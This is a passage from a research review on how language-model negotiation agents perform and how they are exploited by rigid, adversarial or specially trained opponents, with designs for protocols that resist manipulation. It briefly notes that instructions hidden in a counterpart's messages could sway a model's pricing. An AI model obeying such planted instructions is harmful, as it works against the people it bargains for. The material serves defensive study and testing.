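In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer valued it at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, leaving a $10,000 zone of possible agreement. In one condition they could exchange only prices, and in another they could write freely. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against itself 100 times: GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, from spring 2025. The researchers compared the models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment.

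| Negotiators | Median price, offers only | Median price, free text | Seller's share of the surplus at the offers-only price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,000 | $228,500 | 30% |
| o4-mini | $226,000 | $226,300 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

Removing the text changed the median price by at most $500, so the low prices don't come from one agent talking the other down.

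All four buyers opened at $225,000, which was exactly the seller's limit. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to work out how much room they had to negotiate. But the buyers may simply have started from their target price. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a related set of scenarios, set a target of $225,000 and a ceiling of $235,000, and the main condition may have used the same target. Opening at $225,000 was also reasonable, since it won two of the four buyers the entire surplus.

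The sellers look weaker. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini came down from an asking price of $240,000 to their own limit in about five turns, as if the seller in the running example had sold at $60. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the two sellers revealing their limits early. Their figures don't clearly support this, because the two sellers' anchors, $228,000 and $227,000, are about the same as those of the two sellers they call more assertive. The paper also uses "anchor" ambiguously, to mean the first offer in one place and the middle of the range that an agent's offers cover in another.

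Because each model played itself, the experiment can't show how much of a low price was due to a firm buyer and how much to a soft seller. It also didn't test the buyer or the seller against an opponent trying to take advantage of it.

### Measuring pace and rigidity

The concession rules of Faratin and colleagues produce offers that either speed up or slow down throughout. People often do something else. They hold firm, concede quickly in the middle, and then hold firm again. To capture this, Shah and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

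offer(x) = d + b·tanh(a·x − c)

Here x is the round, d is the middle of the range, b is half the total movement, a sets how quickly the offers change, and c shifts the fast part earlier or later. If the buyer in the running example has d = 75, b = 25, a = 0.5 and c = 2.5, it opens at about $50, reaches $75 in round 5 and ends just under $100.

The curve is steepest in the middle, where the buyer raises its offer by a × b, or $12.50, per round. Shah and colleagues turn this peak speed into a score they call burstiness. They first rescale a and b to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations they fitted, so a burstiness of 0.4 in their paper can't be compared with a score from another study.

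Their rigidity index measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the fast part. The curve bends most sharply 0.66/a rounds before and after its midpoint, so the fast part lasts 1.32/a rounds, and

rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|a|·T)

where T is the number of rounds. For this buyer the fast part lasts 2.6 of the ten rounds, from about $60.50 to $89.50, and the index is 0.74. A buyer with a = 0.2 spreads its concessions over 6.6 rounds and scores 0.34. A high score therefore means one short burst of concessions between long periods of holding firm.

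When negotiators could exchange only offers, people scored 0.60 as buyers and 0.65 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.04, which means they conceded in steady steps throughout. GPT-4o-mini sellers scored 0.71, so they held firm and then conceded quickly.

These scores are rough. The negotiations averaged only about five turns, and a curve with four adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any handful of offers, whether or not the agent behaves like the curve. Taking the median over 100 negotiations only partly solves this. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns in which an agent repeats its offer or refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.

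In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave one or both sides good or poor alternatives and more or less time pressure, in six combinations. A sensible buyer with several other houses available should offer less than a buyer with none. When the agents exchanged only offers, however, the buyers' anchors mostly stayed the same. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini stayed at or near $225,000, GPT-4o-mini around $226,500, and GPT-4.1-nano between $231,000 and $234,000. Knowing which model it faced would therefore help a seller predict the coming offers more than knowing the buyer's situation.

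In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, more capable models realised more of the possible surplus and were less likely to sign contracts that lost them money. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to show this, and larger comparisons contradict their conclusion.

### Generous offers

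*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trading game without messages. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two accept or refuse. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

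The researchers compared 216 people, two language models from May 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a program written for the game, which they call a Bayesian agent. The program works out its offers in the following way:

1. It lists the values that each other player might have and how likely they are.
2. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that someone accepts.
3. It makes the offer with the highest result.
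4. When a player accepts or refuses, it crosses out the values that don't fit the answer.

Suppose the program values blue chips at 90 cents each and offers four green chips, worth $2 in total, for five of them. It gains $2.50 if a player accepts. Each of the other two players accepts if they value blue chips at less than 40 cents, which has a one-in-three chance. The chance that at least one accepts is five in nine, so the average gain is $1.39. Offering six green chips raises the chance of a trade to about 80 per cent but cuts the gain to $1.50, so the average falls to $1.20. The program therefore makes the lower offer, which is often refused. It also learns from each refusal that the player values blue chips at 40 cents or more.

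Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the highest possible total gain, compared with 54 to 69 per cent for people and GPT-4o and 42 to 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other language models accepted these offers readily, but the models that made them then lacked the chips for better trades later in the game. A more elaborate prompt that made the model draft several proposals and choose among them didn't help much.

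A counterpart could take advantage of an agent that offers five chips for one. Qian and colleagues warn of this but didn't test it, because each group contained only one type of agent. The scores are also group totals, so they show that the programs found more worthwhile trades but not that they took money from anyone. The programs could be exploited too, because they accept any trade with a positive gain. A player that knew this could offer them a cent of profit every time.

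The two Llama agents that Albayaydh and Zhao tested under their structured format behaved similarly, conceding too early and drifting towards splits that looked fair. Neither experiment used a recent large model. Qian and colleagues tested two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and found that they couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

### Benchmarks of exploitability

One way to measure an agent's exploitability is to compare its play with a Nash equilibrium, in a game simple enough for the researcher to calculate one. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, does this for language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. It also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, were vulnerable to anchoring and strategic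 pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

This nearly addresses whether a counterpart can profit from a model's habits, but the abstract doesn't include model names or figures for the losses, so the size of the problem remains unclear. Auctions and public goods games also differ from alternating offers, because bidders compete with rivals and contributors to a public good have no single counterpart to exploit.

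When a game is too complicated to solve exactly, researchers can treat each agent as one fixed strategy, have every pair play many times, and use the average earnings from each pairing to calculate an equilibrium among the agents in the pool. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this for nine language-model variants, a few agents trained by reinforcement learning and some simple hand-written strategies. The agents divided a set of items that each valued differently.

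Tough, a rigid hand-written strategy, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini (early 2025) and GPT-4o (2024) were the least exploitable and had the best balance of total value and fairness. Adding strategic advice to the prompts in stages reduced blatant mistakes.

The result fits the theory of commitment types, since a flexible agent does best to give way to one that never will. Not every concession to Tough is therefore an error, and the better test is whether Tough earned more from a model than an ordinary opponent did. If an ordinary seller in the running example makes $20 from a buyer model and Tough makes $35, the model's exploitability is at least $15. It could be higher, because the pool may not contain the opponent that would do best against that model. Smithline and colleagues don't specify in their summary whether the agents could also send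 messages, which matters for applying the result to a structured protocol.

### A fixed counterpart

When models negotiate against each other, it is hard to tell why one did badly. TERMS-Bench, the test environment with randomised first offers mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by using a scripted counterpart. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 13 language-model agents, including leading systems from the major providers at the time. Each agent played the same 1,800 price negotiations.

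The counterpart has a hidden limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a stance that may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It comes in six versions. In some, the tone of its messages reflects its real stance, and in others the tone reveals little about it. One version makes noisy offers, and an adversarial one bargains hard and writes messages meant to create pressure. The tone never changes the prices the counterpart offers, so an agent that ignores the messages can misread the counterpart's stance but misses no offer.

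In some of the negotiations no profitable deal exists, and the right move is to leave. In the others, the main score is the agent's share of the surplus, with failed talks counted as zero. The agent also reports its beliefs about the counterpart, which the researchers compare with the truth.

Nearly all the leading models closed nearly every possible deal, so a firm that looked only at the percentage of deals closed would see hardly any difference between them. The models differed in how much surplus they took, how well they used the counterpart's messages, how accurate their beliefs were and how reliably they kept to the rules.

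Zhang and colleagues also designed a way to find the cause of a poor result. They give the agent the exact odds for each type of counterpart, then tell it the counterpart's true type, and compare both results with the best possible play, which they can calculate because the counterpart is a known program. Suppose a seller agent earns $14 unaided, $16 with the correct odds, and $19 when it knows the true type, while perfect play would earn $26. Poor inference then accounts for $2 of the $12 loss, unavoidable uncertainty for $3, and failure to act well on correct information for the remaining $7. Cosentino and colleagues found this last kind of failure in agents that knew each other's priorities and gained nothing from knowing them.

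The adversarial counterpart is harsh, but it follows the same script against every agent and doesn't look for each agent's weaknesses. It therefore tests how agents cope with pressure, and an opponent built to exploit a particular agent might take more from it. Because the counterpart sends messages as well as offers, it is also impossible to say how much of the pressure came from its prices.

### What strong bargainers take from weak ones

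In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, five language models from 2025 played each other as buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. The agents made formal offers but could also send messages. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in the deals it closed.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
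| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

The strongest seller, o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. Flash was the weakest buyer. In each round it gave up, on average, 67 per cent of the gap between its last offer and its limit. At this pace, a buyer with a limit of $100 that started at $50 would next offer $83.50, then $94.60, then $98.20. This is a faster concession than the conceder rules described earlier produce. Despite these concessions, Flash closed the fewest deals of any buyer.

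As a seller, o3 took 88.4 per cent of the surplus from Flash but only 67.7 per cent from a copy of itself. In the running example, that is a profit of $35.40 instead of $27.10. Flash was therefore the easier target, but these results don't fully measure its exploitability because o3 used its usual strategy rather than one designed to beat Flash.

The tournament also included 200 items per pairing for which the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's limit, so no profitable deal existed. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations and Flash in 9.5 per cent. The sellers had instructions to check every deal against their limit before accepting it. When o3 played both sides, the seller never sold below cost. These sales are stronger evidence than a small share of the surplus, because no reasonable bargaining strategy involves selling at a loss.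 But o3 could make arguments as well as offers, and the results don't separate their effects.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. Then, in reinforcement learning, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and received higher rewards for better results. The table shows three of the effects of this training, measured against GPT-4.1.

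| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Possible deals closed by the 14B seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's deals where none was profitable | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, but the larger seller lost many sales as a result. Reinforcement learning undid both changes because the reward gave nothing for surplus whether the agent walked away or accepted a loss. A seller therefore had no reason to refuse a bad deal, and any profitable deal earned it something. This kind of training can produce an agent that would give in easily to a stubborn counterpart, even though its reward includes its own profit.

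### A buyer trained against one seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports a very different result. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the seller was a copy of it from before this training. The environment stopped the seller from selling below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the bargaining range, and it lost points for exceeding its budget or closing a deal when no profitable price existed, so it scored higher by walking away from such deals.

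On 128 products not seen in training, the trained buyer kept 84 per cent of the range in the deals it made, compared with 24 per cent for the untrained version. In the running example, the price would fall from about $90.40 to $66.50. The trained buyer also closed more deals, 92 per cent compared with 73 per cent. Training against a fixed seller searches for whatever works best against it, so the gap is a fair measure of how exploitable that seller was by an opponent that could use both prices and words. Some of the gain reflects the untrained buyer's incompetence, since it exceeded its budget in a tenth of its negotiations. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the best of the untrained models, kept 44 per cent of the range against the same seller.

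The buyer's learned strategy also worked against a seller it had not faced in training. With GPT-5.4 on high reasoning as the seller, the trained buyer averaged 41 per cent of the range over all negotiations, compared with 18 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The trained buyer closed fewer of the possible deals (75 per cent, compared with 91 per cent), but its better prices more than made up for the lost deals.

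It is uncertain how much the buyer would gain if it could only exchange offers. Early in training it made very low offers, the sellers walked away, and the number of deals fell. Later its opening offers dropped again, but it still closed about 90 per cent of the deals. The researchers attribute this to better persuasion. If they are right, a buyer limited to offers would gain much less. But learning when to raise an offer, and by how much, could produce the same recovery in deals. The researchers didn't test this by training a buyer without dialogue.

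The same study tested how buyers respond to stubborn sellers. One version of the seller praised its own position and refused nearly every offer. In completed deals with this seller, the trained buyer kept 0.133 of the range and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning kept 0.016, or about $5.30 and $0.64 of a $40 surplus. Their average rewards, which also count failed talks and penalties, were 0.117 for the trained buyer and −0.001 for GPT-5.4.

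The trained buyer got eight times as much as GPT-5.4 from the same seller, so the seller was willing to concede more, and GPT-5.4 failed to discover this. Accepting 64 cents was not necessarily wrong, since it would be better than nothing if the seller refused to concede more. The seller kept nearly everything by refusing, which an agent can also do through offers alone.

Another version of the seller was insulting, and GPT-5.4's share of the range fell to 0.139 in those deals. An offer-only protocol would remove the insults but not any extra firmness that came with them.

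### How much evidence there is for an attack by offers alone

A direct demonstration of manipulation through offers alone would need a language model as the target, a protocol without messages, and an opponent designed or trained to exploit that model. The house sale and the chip game have the target and the protocol but no such opponent. The tournament and the trained buyer have strong opponents, but those opponents could also send messages. In the freight study by Nguyen and colleagues, a language-model broker faced carriers that bargained hard but were not designed to exploit it.

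The two workshop papers on exploitability both found that a hostile or rigid opponent does well against some language models. Neither shows how much an opponent gains when the two sides alternate offers on a price and the opponent can send only numbers.

The indirect evidence is stronger. Removing text hardly changed prices in the house sale and left the overall split of the surplus nearly the same in Liang and Xu's rerun, so an opponent that bargains well with messages probably keeps much of its advantage without them. But the agents in both experiments used words in an ordinary way. An agent that had learned to rely on false claims and persuasion would lose more from a ban on text.

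The tests described here also used older models, from 2024 to early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Newer models may concede less and keep to their limits more reliably, as the stronger models did in the tournament. They may also be better at finding other agents' weaknesses. A firm that runs a cheap or old model as its buyer could therefore get worse results over time, because the sellers it meets will improve while its own agent stays the same.

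## Designing agents and protocols that are harder to exploit

An agent that never responds to its counterpart is hard to manipulate, but it also misses deals that a more flexible agent would close. As shown earlier, a buyer that opens at $50 and gives up k dollars for each dollar the seller gives up meets a seller that opens at S at the price

price = 50 + k(S − 50)/(1 + k)

| k | Price if the seller opens at $110 | Gain to the seller from an extra dollar in its opening, k/(1 + k) | Opening that takes the buyer to its $100 limit |
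|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 50 cents | $150 |
| 0.5 | $70 | 33 cents | $200 |
| 0.25 | $62 | 20 cents | $300 |
| 0.1 | $55.50 | 9 cents | $600 |

The last column shows that a low k doesn't cap the loss, because the exploiter can open with a more extreme price. A low k also prevents some honest trades. A seller with a cost of $65 that opens at $110 sells to the first buyer at $80 but would lose money selling to the third at $62, so that trade fails and its $35 surplus is lost. The seller would have to open at $125 or more to get $65 from the third buyer, so an unresponsive buyer gives honest sellers a reason to inflate their asks.

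The best value of k depends on the sellers. If their costs range evenly from $40 to $100 and they all open at $110, the buyer averages $13.30 per negotiation at k = 1, $15 at k = 0.5 and $13.90 at k = 0.25. But k = 0.5 is the best of the three only as long as sellers don't adjust their opening offers to it.

In repeated dealings, adapting well can invite exploitation. If a buyer learns that a seller always holds out for $96, its best response is to pay $96, which gives every seller a reason to hold out for $96. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm meant to remove that incentive. The algorithm holds a set of strategies, each suited to one class of opponent, and looks for the one that fits. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a punishing strategy that enforces a fair outcome, so an opponent gains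 nothing by choosing an approach that leaves the algorithm with less than its fair share. This requires many rounds with the same opponent, so it doesn't help in a single sale.

### Fixing the plan before the first offer

An anchor cannot affect a plan that the agent made before it saw the anchor. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give an algorithm that computes the whole sequence of offers in advance. It needs the value of each possible deal to the agent, an estimated chance that the other side would accept it, and the value of the agent's fallback if the talks fail. For two offers worth u₁ and u₂, with chances a₁ and a₂ and a fallback worth r, the expected value is

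a₁u₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂u₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)r

The algorithm first picks the best offer, then repeatedly adds whichever offer raises the expected value most, and then sorts the offers from most to least favourable. Florijn and colleagues report a proof that this finds the best sequence. It is also quick, taking about 26,000 steps for 51 possible prices and ten rounds.

Suppose the buyer considers three prices and has time for one offer.

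| Offer | Profit | Chance of acceptance | Expected value with no fallback | Expected value if another seller offers $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $35 | 20% | $7 | $23 |
| $75 | $25 | 50% | $12.50 | $22.50 |
| $90 | $10 | 80% | $8 | $12 |

With no fallback, the buyer should offer $75. If it can buy from another seller at $80, it should take the bigger risk and offer $65. If it has no fallback but has time for two offers, the algorithm has it offer $65 first and then $75, for an expected value of $17.

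That last result assumes that each acceptance is an independent random event. If the seller instead accepts any price above its cost, its refusal of $65 is a sign that its cost is high, and its chance of accepting $75 falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. Offering $65 and then $75 is now worth $14.50, less than the $15.50 from offering $75 and then $90. When bargaining over a price, the agent should therefore base its plan on a distribution of the seller's possible costs.

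An agent that follows a fixed plan also ignores any honest information in the counterpart's opening offer. It must at least accept any ask below its own next offer, or it may pay $75 to a seller that asked for $70. Because the planned offers rise, a seller that knows the plan can wait for the last one.

### Stopping short of the limit

The buyer can limit how much a seller gains by waiting by ending its offer curve below $100. The freight broker of Nguyen and colleagues does this by moving its offers toward its target price instead of the top of its price band. If the buyer with β = 0.5 ends its curve at $80, it offers $54.80 in round 4 and $69.20 in round 8. A seller that calculates the buyer's limit from those offers will get $80.

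The buyer loses some deals this way. If sellers' costs range evenly from $40 to $100, a third of them can't trade at $80. But if every seller waits for the last round, a buyer that goes up to $100 earns nothing, while one that stops at $80 earns $20 from each seller who can still trade, or $13.30 on average across all sellers.

This defence works only if the agent actually stops at its cap. If its owner lets it go to $100 in an emergency, sellers will learn to create emergencies. A false cap also fails the disclosure test, which gives an honest owner another reason to make the cap real.

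### Random curves and mixed rules

A buyer can use randomness to hide its rule in two ways. It can draw a new β and end-point for each negotiation, so a seller that negotiates once under a false name learns little about the next negotiation. The seller can still fit a curve to the offers within a negotiation, but the buyer can make that harder, mainly in the early rounds, by adding a random amount of about a dollar to each offer.

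Neither kind of randomness stops a seller from waiting, because a seller that waits for the last offer doesn't need to predict it. Random offers also make an agent harder for its owner to check, though an owner that keeps the random seed can reproduce every offer afterwards.

Mixing rules protects against one tactic at a time. Suppose a buyer gives three quarters of the weight to a rule that rises linearly over time from $50 to $100 and one quarter to a rule that matches the seller's concessions dollar for dollar, both capped at $100. The table shows the price that a seller with a cost of $60 gets.

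| Seller's tactic | Time-based rule | Matching rule | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask $100 throughout and wait for round 10 | $100 | no deal | $87.50 |
| Ask $200, drop to $100, settle in round 1 | no deal yet ($55) | $100 | $66.25 |
| Ask $200, drop to $100, wait for round 10 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The mixture costs a seller money if the seller uses only one tactic, but a seller that fakes a concession and also waits still takes the whole surplus. A stricter buyer always makes the lower of the two rules' offers. This defeats the first two tactics but not the third, and it loses deals with honest sellers that open close to their limit. If a seller with a cost of $80 opens at $100 and comes down to $82, the matching rule never goes above $68, and the deal fails. The mixture would have reached $92 by round 10.

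### Keeping the language model away from the price

A language-model agent can abandon its plan mid-negotiation. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by letting a formula set every price and decide when to accept, while the language model only puts those decisions into words. The formula never reads the carrier's messages, so an instruction hidden in one can't change the price. The same inputs always produce the same offer, which makes decisions easy to audit, and the operator can switch to a cheaper model without changing how the agent bargains. None of their experiments included an injection attack, but the argument holds as long as the model can't change the formula's inputs. If the model may revise the target or β between rounds, a persuasive counterpart can influence the price by getting the model to change them.

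Under an offer-only protocol, the model has no messages to write, so this defence amounts to using a conventional program. The program takes little compute and never sells below cost, but it has the weaknesses of its formula, and a counterpart that has worked out the formula can count on the program to follow it every time.

A lighter version lets the language model choose the offers and has code reject any that break the limit. This stops the worst errors, such as the below-cost sales in the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, but it does not protect the agent's share of the surplus. In the experiment that trained a buyer against a fixed seller, the buyer took 84 per cent of the bargaining range even though the software blocked sales below cost.

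### Limiting the stake on an opponent model

An agent that estimates its counterpart's limit can profit from the estimate or be fooled by it. Game theorists have studied this problem, mostly in poker, as safe opponent exploitation. An agent exploits safely if it takes advantage of its opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game, meaning the average result it could secure against any opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies repeated games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Its strategies have an explicit risk allowance that depends on the opponent model and the history of the match.

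The coin game of matching pennies shows why some risk is unavoidable. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins $1 if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. Suppose the first player believes the other will show heads, and trusts that belief to a degree λ between 0 and 1 by showing heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. If the belief is right, the first player earns $λ on average, $(1 − λ) less than the most it could earn. If the other player always shows tails, the first player loses $λ on average, $(1 + λ) worse than if it had always shown tails too. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy improves on this tradeoff, so trusting the belief more adds as much to the average loss when it is wrong as to the average winnings when it is right.

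Exact guarantees require a known equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for large games. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) therefore guarantee only that the agent will do no worse than the worst case of its starting strategy. They tested this on simplified forms of poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win from each candidate strategy and uses the result to control how much risk the agent takes.

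In bargaining, these guarantees provide almost nothing. A seller can refuse every offer, so the most a buyer can guarantee itself is a gain of $0, which any buyer that never pays more than $100 already has. Bargaining also isn't zero-sum, since both sides lose from an impasse. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, addresses such games with a method that weighs the agent's confidence in a prediction against a safety margin set in advance. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays its own best response. This is a more useful way to think about a seller, because a self-interested seller is a more realistic worry than one that would give up its own profit to hurt the buyer.

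Suppose the buyer has fitted a curve to the seller's asks and estimates its limit at $95. A buyer that trusts the estimate offers $97.50 in the last round and earns $2.50. A cautious buyer lets the estimate move its final offer by at most $5 from its planned $80, so it offers $85. A seller whose cost really is $95 refuses, and the cautious buyer earns nothing instead of $2.50. A seller with a cost of $60 that was following a false curve accepts, because it earns $25 instead of nothing, and the buyer earns $15. The cautious buyer earns more on average if more than one in six sellers with such a curve are bluffing.

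The $5 allowance limits the damage from a false signal, but the seller can still collect the $5 every time. The buyer also needs a sensible starting point. If sellers' opening offers in earlier deals influenced the planned $80, the buyer is already anchored before the allowance applies.

### Deadlines, bounds and identities

A platform can protect agents that are too simple to protect themselves. The format proposed by Albayaydh and Zhao fixes the deadline when the talks begin, so neither party can suddenly shorten them and both know which round is last. But knowing the deadline also lets a prober work out a limit from a fitted curve.

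A fixed deadline also doesn't remove the advantage of making the last offer, which was worth $38 in the running example. A platform could alternate which side makes the last offer from one deal to the next, but that helps only parties that deal with each other often.

Bounds on offers stop absurd openings. If the platform rejects asks above $200, the buyer with k = 0.25 pays at most $80. The buyer with k = 1 still goes to $100, so the buyer needs both the bound and a low k for protection. The bounds can also become an anchor. If the bounds are $0 and $200, and the two sides open at them and concede dollar for dollar, they settle at $100 and the seller takes the whole surplus. With bounds of $40 and $120, they settle at $80. Whoever chooses the bounds then influences every price, and a platform that earns a percentage of each sale has a reason to choose high ones.

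Limiting the number of offers makes probing less precise, whether the target is an automatic price or a concession curve. But a tight limit also penalises agents that protect themselves by conceding slowly, because they need more rounds to reach a deal. For example, a seller that comes down $10 a round from $110 meets the buyer with k = 1 after three rounds and the buyer with k = 0.25 after five.

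These limits do little if a seller can return under a new name. In A2A, each agent has an Agent Card, a description that others can look up, and version 1.0 lets agents sign these cards to prevent impersonation. Signing doesn't stop one owner from registering twenty agents, so the platform also has to tie each agent to a verified person or firm, or charge for each identity.

Stable names let buyers learn which sellers make "final" offers that aren't final, but sellers can learn a buyer's concession rule just as easily. A buyer with a weak rule may do better if it stays anonymous.

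### Rules that make concessions permanent

Some platforms and agents, including the freight broker, forbid withdrawing a concession. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 3.2 per cent of negotiations, this rule made their broker hold its offer after its price target fell. Of those negotiations, 29.7 per cent ended in a deal, compared with 65.1 per cent overall. The rule may not have caused the whole difference, since a lower target leaves less room for agreement even without the rule.

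A ban on retraction also helps an exploiter. Suppose the buyer matches concessions dollar for dollar. The seller opens at $150 and drops to $130, so the buyer raises its offer from $50 to $70. The seller then refuses to move, and the buyer realises that the first ask was padded. If the buyer can retract its offer, it can return to $50 until the seller makes a real concession. Under the ban, it can't offer less than $70 for the rest of the talks. The seller can now invent a demand for a deposit, drop it, and collect another $10. Because the buyer can't take back any increase, the seller can keep trying new tactics without risking what it has already gained.

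Albayaydh and Zhao's schema may create the same effect by accident. Its acceptance message refers to an earlier offer, but no rule requires that offer to be the latest. Read literally, the schema would let a seller in round 9 accept the buyer's earlier offer of $70, even though the buyer had returned to $50 in round 5. A rule that only the most recent offer can be accepted would prevent this.

If agents can withdraw offers freely, a seller could ask $80 until the buyer is ready to accept and then ask $95 just before the deadline. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Pinata Winoto and others on a protocol that allows withdrawals. It produced a higher surplus among fully rational agents, but the gain shrank as the agents became less rational. A compromise would let an agent take back its last concession if the other side has not moved for two rounds. This would protect the buyer from a seller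 that inflates its ask once and then refuses to move, but a seller could get around it by conceding a token dollar.

### Sealed offers

Most of the exploits in this field depend on a sequence of moves. If both sides submit one sealed price at the same time, neither can anchor, probe, fake a curve or wait for the other to concede. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a sealed auction format in which each bidder sends its bid with a commitment, a scrambled code computed from the bid and a secret number. When the bidder later reveals the secret number, anyone can check that the bid hasn't changed. In their schema, though, the auctioneer can read the bid before the close because it is sent with the code. An auctioneer that works for the seller could use this information, so a safer version would send only the code at first.

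In one experiment, three bidders competed in an auction, valuing the item at 40, 65 and 90 in the standard example. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always the best choice. The Llama 4 model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 model did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100, so rules that reward honest bidding do not guarantee that a language model will bid honestly. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models, so a platform that checked only who won would have missed the difference.

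Second-price auctions need competing bidders. For one buyer and one seller, the simplest sealed game splits the difference: if the buyer's price is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average, and otherwise they don't trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, discuss this game, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had analysed. Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In equilibrium,

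seller's price = ⅔ × cost + $25

buyer's price = ⅔ × limit + $8.33

The seller with a cost of $60 names $65, the buyer with a limit of $100 names $75, and they trade at $70. A seller with a cost of $80 would name $78.33, which is more than the buyer's $75, so a deal worth $20 would fail. In general, they trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's cost.

Both sides misstate their limits, but neither is deceived, because each knows the formula the other uses and could work out the true limit from the price. The lost trades therefore result from ordinary shading, and they remain after the protocol has removed every opportunity for manipulation by order and timing.

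### What no protocol can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem covers one seller with one object and one buyer, and it assumes that:

- each knows its own limit, and sees the other's as a random draw from a known range;
- the two draws are independent, and every value within each range is possible;
- the ranges overlap, so that sometimes a trade is worthwhile and sometimes it isn't;
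- both care only about their average gain in money and don't mind risk.

Under these conditions, no set of rules can simultaneously make honesty each side's best choice when the other side is honest, ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part, complete every worthwhile trade and no others, and run without outside money.

The theorem also covers protocols in which nobody reports a limit, such as ten rounds of alternating offers. This follows from what economists call the revelation principle. For any bargaining game with equilibrium strategies, a coordinator could ask each side for its limit in confidence, work out what the two strategies would have done, and impose the result. If a side could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by playing as though its limit were different, so its strategy wouldn't have been its best choice. Any protocol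 that completed every worthwhile trade would therefore have a version that did so with both sides reporting their limits honestly, which the theorem rules out.

The running example shows where the money runs out:

1. To make honesty pay for the buyer, charge it the lowest limit it could have reported and still got the item. That is the seller's cost, $60. The buyer's own report then affects whether it trades but not what it pays.
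2. By the same logic, pay the seller the highest cost it could have reported and still sold. That is the buyer's limit, $100.
3. The platform receives $60 and pays out $100, so it loses $40, which is the whole surplus.
4. The platform could try to recover the loss with an entry fee. But a buyer whose limit is close to $0 expects to gain almost nothing, and any fee would keep it away. The same is true of a seller whose cost is close to $100.

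Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer scheme of payments avoids the deficit. If F₁(t) is the chance that the seller's cost is below t, and F₂(t) the chance that the buyer's limit is, the smallest subsidy that works is

subsidy = ∫ F₁(t)·(1 − F₂(t)) dt

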